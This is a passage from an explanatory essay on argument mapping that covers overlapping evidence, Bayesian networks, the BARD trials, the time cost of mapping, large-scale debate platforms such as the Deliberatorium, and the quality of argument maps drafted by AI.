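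A careful mapper could add an objection that the *Courier* copied its story. That works for outright copying, but sources often overlap only in part, and the distinction between co-premises and separate reasons doesn't cover partial overlap. The reports aren't co-premises, because either could support the claim alone, but they aren't fully separate reasons, because whatever discredits the *Gazette* may discredit the *Courier* too. People also handle overlapping evidence badly without a map. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which people struggled to combine such evidence accurately even when they had precise figures.

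*Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) measures strength with the logarithm of the odds, which turns multiplication into addition. In base 2, each independent report adds 2 and the hiring subtracts 3. The total is 1, or odds of 2 to 1. Adding is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, so only then could a map conveniently show such numbers beside its arrows for readers to add up.

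An ordinary map also doesn't show how uncertainty accumulates across co-premises. Suppose a reason needs five co-premises, each 90 per cent likely to be true and independent of the others. Each looks strong on its own, but the chance that all five are true is only about 59 per cent (0.9⁵). The conclusion may be more probable than that, since it could be true for other reasons. A prose version of the argument would depend on the same five claims, so mapping doesn't cause the weakness.

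### Line thickness, colour and Bayesian networks

Mapping software can show strength. Twardy used a program that coloured strong reasons bright green, strong objections bright red and weaker ones paler. Cullen and colleagues describe maps that use thicker lines for stronger evidence. These conventions show that one reason is stronger than another, which a plain map does not. But the mapper has to judge the strengths, and the reader still has to combine them. If the mapper judges each newspaper report on its own, both lines will be equally thick whether or not the *Courier* copied.

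A Bayesian network combines probabilities using a diagram in which arrows show how the probability of one thing depends on another, and each box has a table of probabilities. *A comparison of graphical methods* (2024) applies Bayesian networks and Wigmore's charts to the Meredith Kercher murder case. A Wigmore chart helps analysts identify questions such as whether a witness is truthful and was in a position to know, while a network can also calculate how evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis.

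Turning a map into a causal network can require reversing its arrows as well as adding numbers. Arrows in a causal network run from causes to effects, so they would go from the sale to the newspaper reports, the opposite direction from the map. Twardy's students drew an arrow from the theory to the results it explained, which would have been right in a causal network.

The drawback is the number of probabilities required. Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* that a box with arrows coming into it needs a probability for every combination of values of its parents (the boxes those arrows come from). A yes-or-no claim with five yes-or-no parents can therefore need 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 probabilities. Even the newspaper example, with an arrow from the *Gazette* to the *Courier* to allow for copying, needs nine.

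Simplifying assumptions can reduce the number of probabilities people have to estimate. In an example from Cruz and colleagues, traffic alone delays a journey 90 per cent of the time and rain alone 60 per cent. If the two act independently, both fail to cause a delay 4 per cent of the time (10 per cent of 40 per cent), so together they cause one 96 per cent of the time, and nobody has to estimate that figure separately. With five such causes and no others, five estimates would be enough instead of 32, though the results are reliable only to the extent that the causes don't interact.

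Bex and Renooij propose using arguments to help build the network. People who know a subject may be more comfortable with arguments than with probabilities, so they set out their arguments, which then limit what the network can look like. In *BARD*, Nicholson and Korb (2020) tried to make networks easier to build. Their system combines short online courses and step-by-step guidance with anonymous group discussion.

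Two trials suggest that beginners can benefit. Cruz and colleagues gave 59 people three difficult probability problems. Those who used a version of BARD without the group features earned 48 per cent of the marks, compared with 32 per cent for those who used a word processor. The effect size was 0.85. The BARD users also had more training, up to three and a half hours compared with an hour and a half for the others.

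Korb and colleagues tested the full BARD system by randomly assigning 256 people to work in BARD teams or alone with ordinary office software. The effect sizes were very large, from 1.4 to 2.2, but part of the advantage probably came from working in teams, and about half the participants dropped out. A network should help most with overlapping evidence, yet the teams' advantage did not grow when one of the problems added such evidence in its second week. The US intelligence research agency that funded BARD had planned its own test but abandoned it because so many volunteers left.

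Neither trial compared networks with argument maps, so they don't show that an analyst should switch from one to the other. Networks also face a version of the restatement objection. Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator, which computes a result from the numbers entered but can't check whether those numbers are right. The problems in their trial supplied the probabilities, but someone building a network for the injecting-rooms argument would have to estimate them, including the probability that results from other countries would carry over to Australia.

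## How much time maps take and how large they can grow

Mapping an argument takes longer than most people expect, even without the dozens of probability estimates that a Bayesian network for a policy dispute can need. Twardy invited readers to map any two-paragraph argument and check the map against the Rabbit Rule and Holding Hands. He predicted that they would need at least 30 minutes to feel sure of the result, and said that nobody believes this until they try. Mapping Hume's argument against necessary connection took him over an hour, although he already knew the argument well.

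### Where the time goes

Software handles the layout, so most of this time goes on decisions. The mapper first has to find the conclusion, and Twardy's students could not agree on one even for the short letter about Shakespeare. The part of the Hume map that Twardy published has 11 boxes. For each of the ten below the conclusion, he had to decide which claim it supported and whether it was a co-premise or a separate reason. Two of the ten were hidden premises, which the original argument left unstated, so he also had to word them himself. In his map of the injecting-rooms editorial, five of the eight boxes are hidden premises.

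Strict checking adds to the work. A mapper who follows the Rabbit Rule strictly has to include premises such as "A hare is a rabbit" and worry about plurals and tenses. Twardy was fairly strict for the first few weeks, though he let students match "human" with "humans". He later relaxed the rule further because strict checking made large arguments too slow to map. When his students asked where to draw the line, he told them to work out any case they were unsure of, and he took marks off only for real mistakes that the rule would have caught.

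Maps used in a course also take time to mark. Twardy's homework sets typically had six problems and nominally took five to ten hours, though van Gelder doubted that students spent anywhere near that long. The tutors marked two problems from each set, chosen more or less at random, so a tutor with 15 students would mark 30 maps. Marking all six problems would mean 90 maps, or 15 hours' work at ten minutes each, and the tutors had only a weekend. Twardy wrote that their load was already near the limit of what was practical and legal to ask of them.

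Some marking is quick. A tutor can write "RR" or "HH" beside a box that breaks one of the two rules, and students soon work out the problem for themselves. Tutors have to explain more when a student misreads an author or chooses premises badly. Twardy called marking the ultimate limit on how much students can learn, and guessed that weekly marked work would push the average gain above 1.0 standard deviation, though nobody has tested this.

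### When a map is worth the time

An outline that includes the same hidden premises as a map and keeps co-premises together requires nearly all the same decisions, so it saves only the time spent drawing boxes and arrows. This is a reason to choose whichever format is more convenient, particularly since students at Galway who wrote outlines did about as well as those who drew maps.

A plain list of reasons for and against is faster because it leaves those decisions out. For the injecting rooms, it would have "fewer deaths" in one column and "more street dealing" in the other. A reader would probably weigh one against the other. The list doesn't show that the case for the rooms depends on a premise about social costs, or that "more street dealing" is a direct objection to that premise.

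Half an hour is too long to spend mapping an editorial that one person will read once. The time is easier to justify when a costly decision depends on the argument, when many people will use the same map, or when a reader suspects a fault but can't find it. Twardy, for example, spent an hour on Hume and learned which premises the argument depended on most. A sensible compromise is to list the reasons first and map only the one the decision depends on.

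### Why large maps are hard to use

Before building Graphionale, Wang and colleagues asked ten people from their own institution, mostly research scientists and graduate students, to try maps of an AI's reasoning. Each participant looked at maps for two common-sense questions and sketched improvements. Some found even these maps too big. One complained of having "to keep dragging around, which is exhausting", and another proposed a limit of three or four layers with three to five boxes in each.

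That allows at most 20 boxes in a view. A debate of 1,000 claims would fill at least 50 views, or 53 if each view after the first repeats the claim it continues from. The limit is only one person's suggestion about short puzzles, and a practised mapper could probably cope with more boxes. But even with 60 boxes to a view, a reader would need 17 views and some way of remembering how they connect.

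Wang and colleagues dealt with size by letting readers fold branches and by shortening each claim to a few words, with the full text available on demand. People who used the finished system rated both features helpful. In an argument map, though, a folded branch may contain the objection that defeats the whole case, and readers won't see it unless they open the branch. Shortened claims are quicker to scan, but the Rabbit Rule and Holding Hands depend on the exact words.

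Repetition is harder to fix. The premise that Australia is similar to other countries in the relevant ways supports the prediction about deaths, and a larger map might need it again for predictions about crime and cost. If the mapper copies it into all three branches, someone may refute one copy and leave the other two unchallenged. If the mapper uses a single box with three arrows, the arrows have to cross the map, and it loses the separate branches that made it easy to follow.

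Contributors may also write claims that are almost identical. "Injecting rooms cut deaths among addicts" and "injecting rooms cut deaths among the addicts who use them" look like duplicates, but evidence for the second may not support the first. Someone has to compare such claims before merging them, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of claims, from 190 pairs for 20 claims to almost half a million for 1,000.

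### Attempts at large debates

The best-documented attempts to map debates among hundreds of people used the Deliberatorium, a web platform developed by Mark Klein at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Contributors break what they want to say into single points and attach each one to the relevant part of a shared map. In its simplest form, a point is a question, a possible answer, or an argument for or against something already on the map. Contributors don't have to distinguish co-premises from separate reasons, which Twardy's students found hardest, but the resulting maps show less about how an argument works than his did.

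At the University of Naples, 220 master's students used the platform for three weeks to discuss what use Italy should make of biofuels. Klein wrote on the Management Innovation eXchange, a website for management ideas, that the students contributed nearly 2,000 posts and that experts judged the map remarkably comprehensive and well organized. About two-thirds of posts had the right structure at first, and about 85 per cent did by the end. Most of the others needed only a simple fix, such as relabelling an "idea" as a "pro".

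Two part-time moderators were enough, though at those error rates they would have had to correct between 300 and 670 posts and check all the others. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Way to Collaborate*, the moderators rejected off-topic posts, helped decide where each new one belonged, and were critical to keeping the map logical. The trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the same students could have produced an equally good review of biofuels by other means.

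A 2012 experiment with supporters of the Italian Democratic Party did have one. The organizers enrolled 640 people to discuss electoral reform and randomly divided them into four balanced groups, two using maps and two using an ordinary forum. The discussion lasted three weeks. Of those enrolled, 373 logged in at least once and 194 posted. The staff times and numbers of ideas in the table below come from Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015), and the last two rows are calculated from them.

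| | Map groups | Forum groups |
|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 320 | 320 |
| Ideas produced | 78 | 290 |
| Moderation during the discussion | 42 hours | 3 hours |
| Turning the discussion into a map afterwards | None | 160 hours |
| Total staff time | 42 hours | 163 hours |
| Staff time per idea | 32 minutes | 34 minutes |

Whether the map or the forum took more staff time depends on what the organizers want at the end. The map took 14 times as much staff work if they only want a discussion, but the forum took nearly four times as much if they want an organized record. The forum also produced nearly four times as many ideas, so the staff time per idea was almost the same. In the map's favour, its ideas came with more than twice as many arguments each. Its moderation was also heaviest in the first week, so a longer discussion might have taken less staff time per post. However, the 42 hours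 exclude the time that contributors spent finding the right place for their posts.

Published accounts of how people responded to the map differ in emphasis. In *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate*, Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues (2018) reported that forum users were more active and had a higher opinion of the collaboration, while the map led people to view and rate each other's posts more and make fewer self-referential arguments. Klein, Spada and Paulson later wrote that people found the map less intuitive than the forum but were about as engaged, interacted more and were more respectful. Both accounts can be right if the forum's extra activity was mostly posting and the map's extra interaction was mostly viewing and rating. All the participants supported the same party and knew they were in a research project, so opponents arguing on an ordinary website might have less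 patience with the format.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Klein (2025) reports a larger trial without moderators, which randomly assigned more than 800 people, nearly all in Britain, to discuss eight newspaper articles on a forum or in the Deliberatorium. The map users wrote 812 posts and the forum users 915, so the extra structure did not deter many people. An automatic tool scored the posts from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to drive others away. The average was 0.14 on the map and 0.19 on the forum. Klein's explanation is that people on a forum have to be extreme to get noticed, while a map keeps every point visible. The tool has known faults, such as giving low scores to sarcasm, and polite posts are not necessarily well reasoned. Klein did not report how many of the 812 posts were in the right place, so the trial does not show whether a map stays usable when nobody tidies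 it.

### Finding a place in a growing map

Readers of Klein's online account repeatedly worried that the more a map contains, the longer a newcomer has to search for the right place to add something. Cristiano Ferri Faria, who worked on a similar project for the Brazilian House of Representatives, thought this would discourage people without technical knowledge of the subject. He also pointed out that some people only want to give testimony, which has no obvious place in a map.

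Klein had already tried software that suggested a location for each post, but switched it off because its suggestions weren't good enough. By 2025 he thought that programs comparing the meanings of posts could largely automate the detection of repeated points. But a contributor could still disagree with the software about where a new point belongs.

People also need help finding their way around a large map when they are not adding to it. Klein (2012), in *Enabling Large-Scale Deliberation Using Attention-Mediation Metrics*, asked how participants could find the issues they were best able to help with, or tell which parts of the map were finished. He proposed measuring activity in each part and using the results to guide participants. In a small meeting, people can usually see how the discussion is going.

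The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* is more pessimistic. Its author has seen about a dozen such projects fail and regularly turns down grant applications for them, arguing that real debates almost never correspond to arguments that anyone could map. In *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, Joyce defends a sprawling map of a public debate because the debate itself sprawls. Joyce's team stopped work on that map when its grant ran out, and now uses automated tools to build maps ten times the size. This answers the objection that such maps can't be built, but a reader who found the first map too large to use will find the new ones no easier unless the software also selects what to show.

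### Asking for structure too early

Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall made a more general objection in *Formality Considered Harmful*, a 1999 paper about software that makes people sort their ideas into fixed types and links. People often don't know how their ideas fit together until they have worked on them for a while. If the software requires a structure at the start, they may give up, or enter a wrong one that they then have to keep using.

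The Italian figures fit this objection, since the forum groups produced far more ideas than the map groups. Students can also fill in a map's structure without thinking much about the argument. Twardy found that early in the semester his students often filled objection boxes with throwaway scenarios like "Maybe this could happen", without suggesting how it could happen or how likely it was. He suspected that some of them were just playing a game of boxes and arrows by his rules. Such objections became much less common after he discussed the problem in a lecture and moved on to harder arguments.

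One reply is that contributors can write freely while someone else adds the structure, either at the time or afterwards. According to Participedia, mapping systems before the Deliberatorium served only small groups and relied on a moderator to turn free conversation into a map. Researchers mapped the Italian forum's discussion after it ended, which took 160 hours. Besides taking time, the person who adds the structure influences what others appear to have said. Klein described a forum at Intel where 300 people wrote 1,000 posts and a team spent more than 160 hours summarizing them. The team found few usable ideas, and many of those it reported came from its own members.

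Michael Harris, an Intel employee, suggested a less demanding approach: people write down their ideas alone before they see the map, then enter them. Klein agreed that this could probably only help. It lets people think before they have to classify anything, and they still decide where their own points go.

### Maps drawn by AI

Software can now draft maps too. To check the quality of Graphionale's maps, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 draw 180 of them for verbal and visual puzzles. After the instructions were revised several times, two people examined the maps and found only five with structural faults, all of which had too many arrows.

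The content was worse, partly because Wang and colleagues had told the model to argue for a randomly chosen wrong answer in 60 of the maps. Of those 60 maps, 30 contained bad inferences, 26 contained false or invented evidence and ten left out something essential. Because the model was following instructions, these figures don't measure how often it makes mistakes on its own, and newer models may well make fewer. But a well-structured map can still contain bad reasoning. The whole set had only five structural faults, so at least 25 of the 30 maps with bad inferences had no structural faults.

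The maps for correct answers were much better, but 15 of the 120 included unnecessary steps and 10 contained claims about the pictures that nobody could reliably check.

AI therefore changes which part of the work takes the most time. Twardy noticed that missing terms are hard to see in one's own map but trivially easy to see in someone else's, so a person can quickly check an AI's map for them. An AI that follows the rules well will leave few such faults. The remaining errors are ones of meaning, such as a false premise or a claim that the author never intended. To find these, a checker may have to return to the original text and repeat many of the mapper's decisions. The people who checked Graphionale's maps had an easier job, since every puzzle had a known answer.

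In large debates, AI can also supply arguments that nobody has raised. According to *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), adding a chatbot to online discussions widened the range of arguments, even when people knew it was an AI. These arguments could fill gaps in a map, but they would also make it larger, and someone would still need to check them.

Having the map drawn for them defeats much of the purpose for students, because much of the gain seems to come from practice in making the decisions themselves. AI might help them more by marking their maps. Twardy thought his students could get two marked problems a week only with automated marking or very experienced tutors, and in Butchart's study, feedback from software raised students' gains. An AI marker could comment on all six homework problems and leave the disputed cases to the tutor, but it would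 have to recognize good maps that differ from its own.
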